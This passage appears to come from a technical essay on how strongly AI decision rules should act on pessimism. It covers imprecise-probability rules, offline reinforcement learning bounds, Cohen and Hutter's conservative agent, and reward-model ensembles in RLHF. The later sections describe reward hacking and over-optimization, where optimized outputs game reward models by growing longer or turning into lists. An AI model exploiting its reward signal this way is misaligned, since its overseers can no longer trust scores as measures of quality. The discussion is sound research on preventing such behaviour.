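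Under these rules, a wide credal set reflects how little the designer knows without also making her more cautious. Troffaes points out that the rules permit fewer actions as beliefs become more definite, while maximin usually selects a single action even in complete ignorance. If evidence narrowed the credence on H3 to between 0.02 and 0.1, only A would be permissible. If it narrowed the credence to between 0.12 and 0.3, only B would be. If the range instead widened to reach 0.5, A, B and C would all be permissible.

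Testing an action for E-admissibility means solving a linear program that searches the credal set for a distribution under which the action does at least as well as every other action. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) suggests finding the maximal actions first and testing only those. Troffaes describes interval dominance, a screen that takes even less computation and rejects an action only if its highest expected value is below another action's lowest. This screen can keep too many actions. If the range ran up to 0.38, C would survive because its highest value (29.8) would be above B's lowest (27.5), although B beats C at every credence.

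### Where the two rules disagree

E-admissibility and maximality give different results in the earlier example, where X scores 10 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, Y scores the reverse, and Z scores 4 under both. If every credence is allowed, Z is not E-admissible, because no credence makes it the best action. Z is still maximal, because no single action beats it under every credence. It beats X when the credence on the first hypothesis is below 0.4, and it beats Y when that credence is above 0.6.

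The rules agree when there are only two actions. They also agree when the agent can randomize freely and the credal set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. In the example, a coin toss between X and Y beats Z whatever the credence, so Z fails both tests. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, credit this result to Walley and show why the boundary matters. In their counterexample, an action ties for best under only one distribution, on the edge of the set. If the set excludes that distribution, the action is not best under any that remain, yet no mixture of the other actions beats it under all of them. A range such as 0.02 to 0.3, with both ends included, avoids the problem.

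Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, argues that agents can rarely choose every mixture of their options, so E-admissibility and maximality really do differ. He describes two opposite gambles and the option of refusing both, with every credence allowed. In the first version, each gamble wins $55 or loses $45. Whatever the credence, one of the gambles has an expected value of at least $5, so refusing is never best. In the second version, each gamble wins $45 or loses $55, and refusing is best when the credence is close to one half. E-admissibility permits refusing only in the second version. Maximality permits it in both, because it compares options only in pairs, and neither gamble beats refusing at every credence.

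Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, disagrees with Levi. He thinks an option that is acceptable against each rival separately should stay acceptable when the rivals appear together, and E-admissibility violates this principle. Levi's position seems stronger, because at least one of two opposite gambles must be a good bet, though neither is guaranteed to be one on its own.

Maximality and E-admissibility also disagree about the action G in the running example, which scores 400 under H2 and −100 under H1 and H3. A beats G when the credence on H3 is below about 0.118, and B beats G when it is above about 0.111. G is therefore never best, so E-admissibility rejects it, but maximality permits it because neither A nor B beats it at every credence. (A system that chose A with probability 0.44 and B otherwise would beat G at every credence, though only by about 0.3 points.)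 This is some reason to prefer E-admissibility when a strong search may find actions that score well under only one hypothesis. The protection is weak, though, because if G scored 410 under H2, it would be best at credences around 0.115 and both rules would permit it.

### Choosing among the permissible actions

The simplest course is to pick any permissible action. Levi says that a person who chooses an E-admissible option need not think it the best. But the choice can matter. If the credence on H3 is really 0.3, A's expected value is 37.7 points lower than B's, and if it is really 0.02, B's is 19.3 points lower than A's. In an AI system, whatever breaks the tie, such as the order of a list or a habit from training, would act as an unexamined decision rule.

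A designer could instead keep a default and depart from it only for an action that beats it at every credence in the range. If the default is doing nothing, the system does B. A does not qualify because its expected value is −4 when the credence on H3 is 0.3. This result is fragile, because if the range ended at 0.28, A would also beat doing nothing, and the default would no longer help to choose between A and B. The result also depends on where the system starts. If it were already doing A, it would continue, because B does not beat A at every credence in the range.

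The table can include asking a person as another action, which the two rules can evaluate like any other. Suppose somebody could tell the system for certain whether H3 is right. The system would then choose C and score 20 if it is, or choose A and score 80 on average if it isn't. Compared with the best immediate action, the answer raises the expected score by 4.4 points when the credence on H3 is 0.02 and by 28.3 when it is 0.3. The recommendation then depends on the penalty for asking.

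| Cost of asking | Permissible actions |
|---|---|
| Below 4.4 | Asking only |
| 10 | Asking and A |
| Above 28.3 | A and B |

So when asking takes little effort, it is justified even with a pessimism strength of zero. But this calculation assumes that the answer is correct. If a person knows no more about H3 than the system does and only says whether she prefers A or B, her answer reflects her own attitude to the worst case.

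### How a second rule brings the parameter back

The remaining option is to apply another rule to the E-admissible actions. Levi gives the example of choosing the one with the highest minimum expected value. This rule picks B, whose lowest expected value is 33.7, compared with −4 for A. Levi denies that this is pessimism. By this stage the agent can't rule out any more actions on the basis of beliefs, and in his view the agent is expressing a further value, a concern for security, without claiming to know that the worst distribution is the right one.

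That may be a fair account of what the agent is doing, but it doesn't determine how much security should count. Levi doesn't require this tie-breaker or any other, and he describes security as a family of criteria that vary with the kind of security the person cares about. Someone could just as well apply alpha-maxmin to A and B, which picks A when α is below about 0.34 and B when it is above. Choosing Levi's tie-breaker amounts to setting α to 1.

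Rules without a visible parameter have the same difficulty. One such rule, a version of minimax regret that Bradley thinks deserves more attention, compares each action with the best one available at each credence in the range and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. A's largest shortfall is 37.7 and B's is 19.3, so the rule picks B. If the range ended at 0.2 instead of 0.3, A's largest shortfall would be 17.3 and the rule would pick A. The choice therefore depends on where the range ends, as it earlier depended on α. Another option is to use the midpoint of the range, 0.16, as an ordinary credence, which also picks B. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, objects that evidence too vague to justify an exact credence can hardly justify acting as if one had it.

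A second rule does less damage when it chooses only among actions that have already passed a test. With a credence of 0.1 on H3, the exponential rule picks C when θ is 10. If it can choose only between A and B, it picks B for every θ below about 1,270. The restriction prevents an unreasonably small θ from making the system choose an action that isn't best under any distribution the designer takes seriously.

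Combining E-admissibility with Levi's tie-breaker can give odd results when the menu changes. In an example of Bradley's, a person bets on a coin whose bias could be anything. One option pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays £3 either way. Both are E-admissible, and the tie-breaker selects the sure £3. Now add an option that loses £1 on heads and pays £8 on tails. The sure £3 is no longer best at any bias, so E-admissibility removes it, and the tie-breaker selects the £10 bet. Adding an option she does not take has changed her choice from a safe one to a risky one. Levi accepts such reversals as a consequence of indeterminate probabilities, but a designer might be alarmed to see a system take more risk because somebody added an action it never uses.

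### Permitting too much

Bradley's main objection to both rules is that they exclude too few actions. Suppose a person must choose between £1 if the next toss of a coin lands heads, and a penny for certain plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. With a fair coin, the first option is worth 50p and the second about 1.1p. But if the credal set includes a coin that never lands heads, both rules permit the second option, because with that coin it pays a penny and the first pays nothing. Both rules reject the second option if the credal set excludes chances of heads below 2% and above 98%, so the problem in this case comes from including such extreme distributions.

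Trimming extreme credences from the set does not solve the problem with A, which remains permissible as long as the set includes any credence on H3 below 0.115. Two per cent is not an extreme credence for a hypothesis that a designer cannot test, so trimming could leave it in the set. A strong search makes this worse, because it tends to find actions like A. Bradley concludes that passing the maximality test is necessary for a reasonable choice but not sufficient. On that reading, the rules only exclude some actions, and the designer still needs another source of caution.

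### Sequences of permissible choices

Elga objects that an agent can make a series of permissible choices and end up with less than she could have guaranteed herself. In his example, someone who cares only about money is offered two bets on a proposition H, one after the other, and knows in advance that both are coming. The bet against H loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. The bet on H wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. If her credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of the bet against H ranges from $12.50 down to −$5, and that of the bet on H from −$7.50 up to $10. She may therefore permissibly refuse each bet and end up with nothing. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this, and he concludes that rational credences must be exact.

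Levi had already answered a similar worry of Walley's by arguing that an agent who expects both choices should consider them together, and that one who doesn't expect the second has nothing to worry about when making the first. This answer works if she can settle both choices at the outset. In Elga's case, though, she decides about the second bet after refusing the first, and at that point refusing again is still permissible.

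Three proposals try to close the gap, and Elga rejects them all.

- Acting could narrow the agent's beliefs, so that refusing the bet against H commits her to a credence in H of at least 0.6. But then someone who put on a raincoat for no strong reason would have to become confident that it will rain.
- She could form a plan with her first choice and keep to it. Elga replies that refusing the bet on H has the same consequences for her whether or not she was offered the other bet earlier, so rationality can't forbid it in one case and allow it in the other.
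- A sequence of choices could be irrational although each choice in it is permissible. Elga thinks this fails for the same reason as planning.

Another reply is that the agent can look ahead. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that this rescues maximin. An agent who knows she follows maximin can predict that she will take the second bet if she takes the first and refuse it otherwise, so she takes both. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, shows that this reply is unavailable to permissive rules, because they leave the later choice open and the agent cannot predict it. Mahtani argues that people whose credences really are imprecise are typically unpredictable in this way. They accept a bet on a whim and could as easily have refused it, so even the maximin reply assumes they are more predictable than they are.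 She thinks the planning and sequence proposals might still succeed if Elga's objections to them can be answered.

Those objections have less force for an artificial agent. Elga asks why a rational person should feel bound by a plan she no longer has a reason to follow. A designer can build the plan into the agent, and has good reason to, since she cares about the total result. In the running example, suppose the system chooses between A and B and also between the safeguard E and the guaranteed 15 points of F. If it makes the two choices separately, the rules permit all four combinations. As with maximin, the result can be B and F, which is worse than A and E at every credence. If the rules apply to whole combinations, they reject B and F.

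| Combination | Best when the credence on H3 is |
|---|---|
| A and F | below 0.075 |
| A and E | between 0.075 and about 0.115 |
| B and E | above about 0.115 |

The total value is a sum, so a combination is best under some distribution only if each of its parts is best under that same distribution. This protects the system from Elga's trap, but it also permits fewer combinations than the rules seemed to allow. Each further decision the policy covers can divide the range of credences again, and with enough decisions, choosing a permissible policy becomes hard to distinguish from choosing a credence on H3 between 0.02 and 0.3.

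## Setting the strength from a confidence level: lessons of offline reinforcement learning

Choosing among several permissible actions usually requires a pessimism strength again, and research on offline reinforcement learning offers a way to calculate one. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act from a fixed set of records, such as hospital files or logs of human driving, and cannot try out actions itself. The designer picks a confidence level, such as 95%, and uses a statistical formula to convert it into λ, here the number of standard errors to subtract from each estimate.

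### Choosing by the lower bound

Suppose a hospital has records of three treatments. Individual results vary with a standard deviation of 1, so an average over n patients has a standard error of 1/√n.

| Treatment | Patients | Average result | Margin | Lower bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.90 | 1.55 | −0.65 | 0.30 |

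Treatment 3 has the highest average only because four patients happened to do well. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it is worse here because the sample sizes are unequal. The pessimistic rule chooses the treatment with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the average minus a margin of λ/√n. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average is far from its true value, gives λ. With k actions, setting λ = √(2 ln(2k/δ)) keeps every average within its margin of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For three treatments and 95% confidence, λ is 3.09, and the rule picks treatment 1.

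We can bound the loss from this choice as follows. Let v be an action's average, μ its true value and b its margin, and suppose that |v − μ| ≤ b for every action.

1. μ_chosen is at least v_chosen − b_chosen, because the margins hold.
2. v_chosen − b_chosen is at least v_best − b_best, because the rule picked the highest lower bound.
3. v_best − b_best is at least μ_best − 2b_best, because v_best is at most b_best below μ_best.

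So the loss is at most twice the margin on the best action. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call this a folklore result. The same steps work for any other action, so the chosen action is never worse than another by more than twice that action's margin. In the example, the loss is at most 0.31. If treatment 3 were really the best, the limit would be 3.09, which gives no protection.

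An optimistic rule, which picks the action with the highest upper bound, is guaranteed to lose at most twice the margin on the action it chooses. That suits a system that can experiment, since each trial shrinks the margin on the chosen action. A system that works from fixed records cannot shrink its margins, so it does better with a guarantee that depends on the margin on the best action, if the records cover that action well.

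The formula puts δ inside a logarithm and a square root, so λ changes slowly with the confidence level. With three treatments, λ is already 2.2 at 50% confidence and only 4.2 at 99.9%. A designer who wants mild pessimism therefore cannot get it by lowering the confidence level.

### Guarantees for sequences of decisions

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends the argument to tasks with many steps, where each action affects later situations. Its method, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step.

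1. For each situation and action, estimate from the records the immediate reward plus the value of the situations that are likely to follow.
2. Subtract a margin for that situation and action, and keep the result between zero and the most that the system could still earn.
3. Choose the action with the highest result, record that result as the value of the situation, and move back one step.

If all the margins hold at once with probability 1 − ξ, then with that probability the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path the best policy would take. Gaps in the records off that path don't affect this bound. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the records covered every situation reasonably well, while Jin and colleagues assumed only that the records came from the task itself.

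For tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, they derived a formula for the margin. They also proved that the rule is minimax optimal up to factors that depend on d and the number of steps H, meaning that no other rule has a much smaller worst-case loss once those factors are set aside. The multiplier in the margin is c·d·H·√ln(2dHK/ξ), where K is the number of recorded runs and c is an unspecified constant. With ten features, ten steps and 10,000 runs, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the multiplier by only about 11%, while doubling c doubles it. The theorem therefore shows how the margin should shrink with data, but the designer still has to choose c, which largely determines the margin's size.

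Later work has sharpened these results, but they still depend on coverage. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025), a review, describes single-policy coverage as arguably the weakest assumption that allows accurate learning. Under this assumption, the records need to include only what one optimal policy would do. The review also covers margins based on the measured variance of outcomes, which are tighter than margins based on their possible range. According to Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, researchers have settled the best achievable worst-case rate for small tasks in which the learner estimates a model of the environment. Steier also notes that reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the records miss what the best policy does, and that little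 is known in theory about what happens when the true values lie outside the class of functions that the learner considers. In large tasks, even a class that contains the true values is often not enough (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*).

The most relevant recent result for language models concerns training that penalizes the KL divergence from a reference policy, a common way to keep a model close to its starting point. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that subtracts a margin from each action's average reward, multiplies the action's reference probability by e^(η × reduced reward), and rescales the results to add up to 1. A small η keeps the policy near the reference. The paper proves that the rule's loss, including the penalty, matches the lower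 limit up to logarithmic factors for every η. For small η, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the usual 1/√n.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues obtained the 1/n rate without any pessimism, but with an extra factor of e^η, which is 2.7 when η is 1 and about 22,000 when η is 10. A designer who already keeps the system close to a trusted reference may therefore need little further pessimism.

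### Pessimism and optimism with the same worst case

Xiao and colleagues showed that minimax optimality gives very little support to pessimism. They studied one-step choices among k actions whose true values lie between 0 and 1, with n recorded results for each action. Their family of rules scores each action as its average result minus λ/√n. A positive λ makes the rule pessimistic, a negative λ makes it optimistic, and λ = 0 scores actions by their averages alone.

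They first proved that every rule, whatever its form, has a worst-case loss of at least a constant times 1/√n for the least-tried action. They then proved that every λ in a symmetric range around zero, up to the size that a confidence bound would use, matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor. The result still holds if each action has its own λ, so a rule may even be optimistic about some actions and pessimistic about others. (The constants are loose. With two actions, the upper limit on the loss drops below 1, the largest loss possible, only when the less-tried action has about 200 results.)

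A small example shows why the sign of λ doesn't matter for the worst case. Suppose one action is worth exactly 0.5 and another is worth between 0 and 1. The records hold four results for the second action, so their average has a standard error of 0.5.

| λ | Largest average loss if the rarely tried action is better | Largest average loss if it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pessimistic) | 0.25 | 0.017 |
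| 0 (neutral) | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| −1 (optimistic) | 0.017 | 0.25 |

Pessimism and optimism have the same worst-case loss, but in opposite circumstances. The neutral rule's worst-case loss is about a third as large. Minimax optimality doesn't reflect this difference because it concerns only how fast the loss shrinks with data. The table gives no reason to prefer pessimism unless the designer has some reason to think that rarely tried actions are usually bad.

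Xiao and colleagues next asked when each rule does well. Pessimism does well if the records thoroughly cover at least one good action. Optimism does well if the records thoroughly cover every action worse than some good action. The neutral rule's guarantee needs both conditions. Pessimism's condition is usually easier to meet. If the records thoroughly cover five of ten actions, chosen at random, pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism with a probability of at least 99.6%. But if they cover one of only two actions, that probability may be only one half.

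Their simulations agreed. With 100 actions, pessimism lost least when the records came mostly from the best action or the tenth best. Optimism lost least when the records covered the actions evenly except for the best one, or the ten best, which they rarely included. With two actions and unequal counts, pessimism and optimism each did best on half of the problems. With equal counts, all three rules choose the same action. When a random half or quarter of the actions were well covered, pessimism did best on more problems as the number of actions grew, eventually on nearly all of them.

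Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule is close to the best on every problem. Take two actions with 25 results each, whose true values differ by 1. Picking the higher average loses about 0.0002 on average, whichever action is better. A rule that adds 0.2 to the first action's average before comparing loses only 0.00001 when the first is better, but 0.0023 when the second is. No single rule can match the rule biased towards the better action on both problems, and the ratio between the losses grows without limit as data accumulate. The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, since both losses shrink towards zero. Still, it means that researchers can't rank offline rules by the standard test they use for systems that learn by experiment.

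Pessimism does win under a criterion used by Xiao and colleagues, who divided the loss on each problem by the error one would make in estimating the best action's value even knowing which action it was. Pessimism is then within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, while the neutral and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. The criterion gives more weight to losses on problems where the records cover the best action well.

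Whether that is a fair way to count depends on who produced the records. If competent doctors chose the treatments, the best one is probably common in the files, so a rule that misses a rare but excellent treatment fails only in an unlikely case. If the records come from a policy with a systematic blind spot, the criterion leaves out the losses that matter. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) explains that a difference in assumptions about the data also reconciles Xiao's results with those of Rashidinejad and colleagues, who found pessimism optimal for a wide range of datasets. Rashidinejad and colleagues fixed how well the data cover the best action before looking for the worst case, and Xiao and colleagues did not.

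Sentenac and colleagues add that the right sign of λ depends on how long the system will run. A pessimistic system competes well with the policy that produced its data, which matters if it will act only a few times. Optimism is better over a long period in which the system can learn from its own results, because trying neglected actions early improves its later choices enough to make up for the initial losses. Their algorithm moves from pessimism to optimism and does nearly as well as the better of the two at any point. A confidence level alone does not account for how long the system will run.

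### A guaranteed floor or a small regret

The formula also doesn't specify what the designer wants to be confident about. Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2024), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, start from a posterior distribution over the true values and look for the choice whose regret is small with high probability. Suppose one action is worth exactly 0 and another has a posterior mean and standard deviation of 1. Any λ above 1 leads to choosing the first.

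| Choice | Value it exceeds with 90% probability | Regret it stays below with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Certain action | 0 (exact value) | 2.28 |
| Uncertain action | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Of two people who both ask for 90% confidence, the one who wants the highest lower bound on the result should take the certain action, while the one who wants to limit regret should take the uncertain action, because it can turn out far better than expected as well as far worse.

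Petrik and colleagues generalized this case to many uncertain actions and proved that pessimism can have arbitrarily more regret than picking the action with the highest posterior mean. With ten actions and a 90% level, their bounds guarantee that pessimism has more regret in problems of this form once λ is above about 2.3, and one published method would set λ at about 10.7. In their simulations, they found no value of λ at which that method beat picking the highest posterior mean. Their own algorithm, which can hedge by choosing among actions at random, did better than both. They concede that lower confidence bounds suit someone who wants a high-confidence floor, so their criticism applies only to using such bounds to limit regret.

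For that narrower purpose, a confidence level does determine λ. If the posterior is normal, the 90% floor is the mean minus 1.28 posterior standard deviations, and the 95% floor is the mean minus 1.64. In the earlier choice between options R and S, S ranked first for any λ above about 0.76, which corresponds to a floor with about 78% confidence. These values are much lower than the 3.09 for the hospital because each describes a single action, whereas Hoeffding's margins must hold for every treatment at once and for many kinds of noise. The same confidence level can therefore give different values of λ, so reporting "95% pessimism" doesn't specify how pessimistic the system is.

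### When the worst case rates everything zero

All of these margins measure noise around one true value per action. When the reward function itself is uncertain, the nearest equivalent is to score each action by the lowest value that any plausible reward function gives it. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study this for a system that draws several responses to a prompt and must return a good one. Each response is either good or bad, and the learner keeps every reward function that agrees with its training labels and rates at least one of the drawn responses good.

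In one of their examples, responses come in a fixed order, and for each prompt every response up to some unknown point is good. The earliest candidate is good under every remaining reward function, so the pessimistic rule selects it. Learning one reward function in advance and optimizing it fails on the same example.

In another, each prompt has two responses. Every reward function rates the first response good on all prompts but one, and on that prompt it rates the second good. For a new prompt, some of the remaining functions rate only the first response good and others only the second. Each response's lowest rating is therefore zero, so pessimism cannot choose between them. Yet always returning the first response would fail on at most one prompt, and if that prompt were common, the training data would probably have revealed it. The pointwise minimum does not reflect this because a single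 zero rating sets the minimum, however many functions rate the response good.

Hanneke and colleagues use pairwise comparisons instead of the worst case. They train a learner on pairs of one good and one bad response. The learner then compares every pair of candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If the comparisons are right, each good response beats every bad one, so a bad response never has the most wins. This method works for a class of reward functions exactly when the class's alignment dimension, a measure of its complexity, is finite. The theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward function, so it does not help when the true function is one that nobody has listed.

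### A share of belief instead of a margin

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, set the strength in a way that looks better suited to uncertain objectives. Their idealized agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world, each of which also predicts rewards. At every step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then follows the policy whose worst expected reward under those models is highest. They describe an agent with β = 0.95 as 95% pessimistic.

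Putting the value hypotheses of the running example in place of the models gives these choices.

| β | Hypotheses included | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | H1 | A |
| 0.6 up to 0.9 | H1 and H2 | B |
| 0.9 or more | H1, H2 and H3 | C |

The parameter is easy to explain, but it shares a weakness with My Favorite Theory. If H1 is split into three equal variants, the rule with β = 0.5 switches from A to B.

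The agent can also ask a mentor, such as a trusted person, to choose for it. It asks when its worst-case value is zero, or with some probability when acting like the mentor might earn much more reward. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its chance of asking falls to zero.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, there is a trap model that matches the true world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. If this model is among those the agent considers, every plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes the event unaided is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability it initially assigns to the trap model. The designers don't need to describe the event or even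 think of it, if the agent's class of models contains the trap.

With β = 0.95, the formula's limit is below 1 only if w is above 5%. If w is one in a million and the designer will accept a 1% chance of failure, β must be 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of mentor-led experience would raise the agent's belief in the true model, which would allow a lower β. But the trap model predicts the same experience until the event occurs, so no amount of safe experience changes the ratio between the agent's beliefs in the two models. That ratio is a prior judgement about how likely an untried event is to be terrible, and the theorem gives a value of β only once that judgement has been made. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes its true reward at every step, which a system with an uncertain objective does not.

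### Doubts that more data does not reduce

A confidence level describes how far an estimate might be from what unlimited data of the same kind would show. Suppose people have rated each of ten actions 10,000 times, on the same scale as the hospital's results. At 95% confidence, the margins are only 0.035. If the raters consistently overrate a persuasive but harmful action by 0.3, its true value lies far outside the interval, and more ratings will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

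The designer can widen every margin by an allowance for such bias. The guarantee still holds, because its three steps require only that the true values lie within the margins. But the allowance does not shrink as n grows, and Hoeffding's inequality can't be used to set its size.

The same steps apply to value hypotheses if each action's interval runs from its lowest score to its highest. Choosing the action with the highest lower end is then maximin, and the loss is at most the width of the truly best action's interval. If H3 is right, C is best and its interval is 10 points wide. If H1 is right, A is best, its interval is 300 points wide, and maximin's choice of C loses 70. So the guarantee is useful only when the hypotheses nearly agree about the best action. Records of expert behaviour give some reason to expect a narrow interval for the best action, because the experts were trying to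 choose well. With value hypotheses, the same reasoning covers only familiar actions that people have long been content with.

This version of the guarantee has no confidence level, and adding one requires credences again. Nobody can draw the true objective repeatedly and count how often a set of hypotheses includes it, so 95% confidence that the set contains the right one can only mean that the designer gives the set a credence of 0.95. The level then matters most where the credence is hardest to defend. Under Cohen and Hutter's rule with β = 0.95, for example, a credence of 0.06 on H3 leads to C and a credence of 0.04 leads to B.

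A designer can still use a confidence level for the scores within a column, because more ratings reduce the error there and a floor of 90% or 95% has a clear meaning.

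## Setting the strength by experiment with learned reward models

A designer who can find out the true value of some outputs can also set λ by trying several values and keeping the one that works best. Researchers have done this mostly with learned reward models, and their papers include values that another developer might copy.

### Reward models and over-optimization

Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which people have marked the response they prefer. The model gives every response a score. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer a response with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores best fit the recorded preferences.

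Developers can use the scores in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty of β for each unit of KL divergence from the original model. Best-of-n sampling also produces a KL divergence from the original model of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.2 for 512.

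Both methods can over-optimize, meaning the score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this with a set-up that most later experiments copy. A large "gold" reward model replaces human judges, who would be too expensive to use for every output. It labels pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models learn from the labels. The researchers then optimize against a proxy while tracking the gold score, which first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levels off or declines. Larger proxies and more data reduce the problem but don't remove it.

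### Three rules for combining several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles, which are groups of reward models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. They compared three ways of combining the members' scores:

- the mean
- the minimum, which is maximin across the members
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the members' scores

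Suppose five members score response J at 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and response L at 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1.5. J has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, while L has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.2. J ranks higher by the mean, and L ranks higher by the minimum. With a variance penalty, the preferred response changes from J to L when λ rises above about 0.13.

Coste and colleagues used proxies with 44 million parameters in their main experiments and a gold model with 7 billion. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles beat single reward models by up to about 30% on the gold score. The gain was up to about 75% when the researchers reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With those noisy labels, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented over-optimization, but the mean did not. In reinforcement learning, neither cautious rule was enough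 to prevent over-optimization by itself, but adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it without visibly reducing performance. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which hurt performance considerably.

They used λ = 0.5 for best-of-n because it performed best, and λ = 0.1 in reinforcement learning. In the example, the rule picks J at λ = 0.1 and L at λ = 0.5. Most reasonable values worked well in their tests, so they suggested that designers may not need to tune λ. But they found this by checking each value against the gold model, which is itself a way of tuning λ. A fixed λ, like γ, is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

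### Errors that every member shares

A penalty on disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can only catch errors that some of the models don't make. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes, combining five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data, but they often disagreed on the outputs that optimization produces. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time.

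Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members shared one. With the largest members and the mean rule, optimized summaries beat those of the original model 90% of the time with different pretraining runs, 87.3% with a shared run, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The choice of rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, the more cautious rules did slightly better for small models on one summarization task, and the minimum was worse overall.

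Even the best ensembles did not prevent some kinds of reward hacking. In preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the outputs were lists. In summarization, the length of the summaries and the longest passage they shared with the source text both doubled. If all five members give a list a score of 3, the variance is zero, so no value of λ lowers its score. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to be uncertain near the boundary between good and bad examples but overconfident far from their training data, and optimization moves outputs away from that data.

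They also found a version of the common-scale problem. Adding the same number to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the preferences it predicts, so each member's zero point is arbitrary. If the fifth member in the example added 10 to both of its scores, the minimum would be 3 for J and 1 for L, so the rule would pick J instead of L. To prevent this, they added a term to the training objective that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

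### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) uses reward models to train language models.

1. Ordinary training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model.
2. Hahami and colleagues replace the single score with a distribution of possible scores, for example one that gives each ensemble member's score equal probability.
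3. As in multiplier preferences, an adversary may shift this distribution at a price of β per unit of KL divergence. If r is the score, the response's value becomes −β ln E[e^(−r/β)].
4. The earlier results for θ carry over to β. A very large β gives the mean, a very small one gives the minimum, and the mean minus the variance divided by 2β is an approximation that is exact for normally distributed scores.

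The last step turns the variance penalty into a special case with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues offer this as a principled default, since developers already have to choose β. The default also keeps the ranking the same when the scale changes. If every score and β double, λ halves, so the penalty doubles along with the mean.

The default uses β both to limit how far the language model may move from the original (step 1) and to measure how wrong the reward model might be (step 3), but the derivation doesn't justify using the same value for both. Hahami and colleagues say that these roles are distinct and that they tie the two coefficients "for simplicity". They add that the second could be c times the first, with c reflecting how much pessimism the designer wants. Then λ = 1/(2cβ), so the designer chooses c instead of λ.

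With the β of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, the default λ is 50, but they used 0.1. Matching that would take c = 500. At λ = 50, a response whose five scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 loses 2 points, even though the lowest of five scores with that spread can be at most 0.4 below their mean. With β = 0.01, the exact formula gives a value at most 0.016 above the lowest score, so in that experiment it would have been nearly the same as the minimum rule. Hahami and colleagues report no experiment comparing the default with a tuned λ.

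β doesn't determine the direction of the adjustment either. The same paper derives a second formula by treating high reward as evidence that a response is optimal and averaging over the uncertainty with Bayes' rule. For normally distributed scores, that formula adds the variance divided by 2β instead of subtracting it. A designer picks the pessimistic version because she expects the optimizer to exploit errors, and that expectation has to come from somewhere other than β.

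### Normality, calibration and small ensembles

Four members score response J high and one scores it low. These scores are far from normally distributed, so the variance penalty is inaccurate for J, much as it was for A in the running example. The table compares the exact formula with the variance penalty at λ = 1/(2β).

| β | λ | J, exact | J, variance penalty | L, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 1.48 |
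| 1 | 0.5 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
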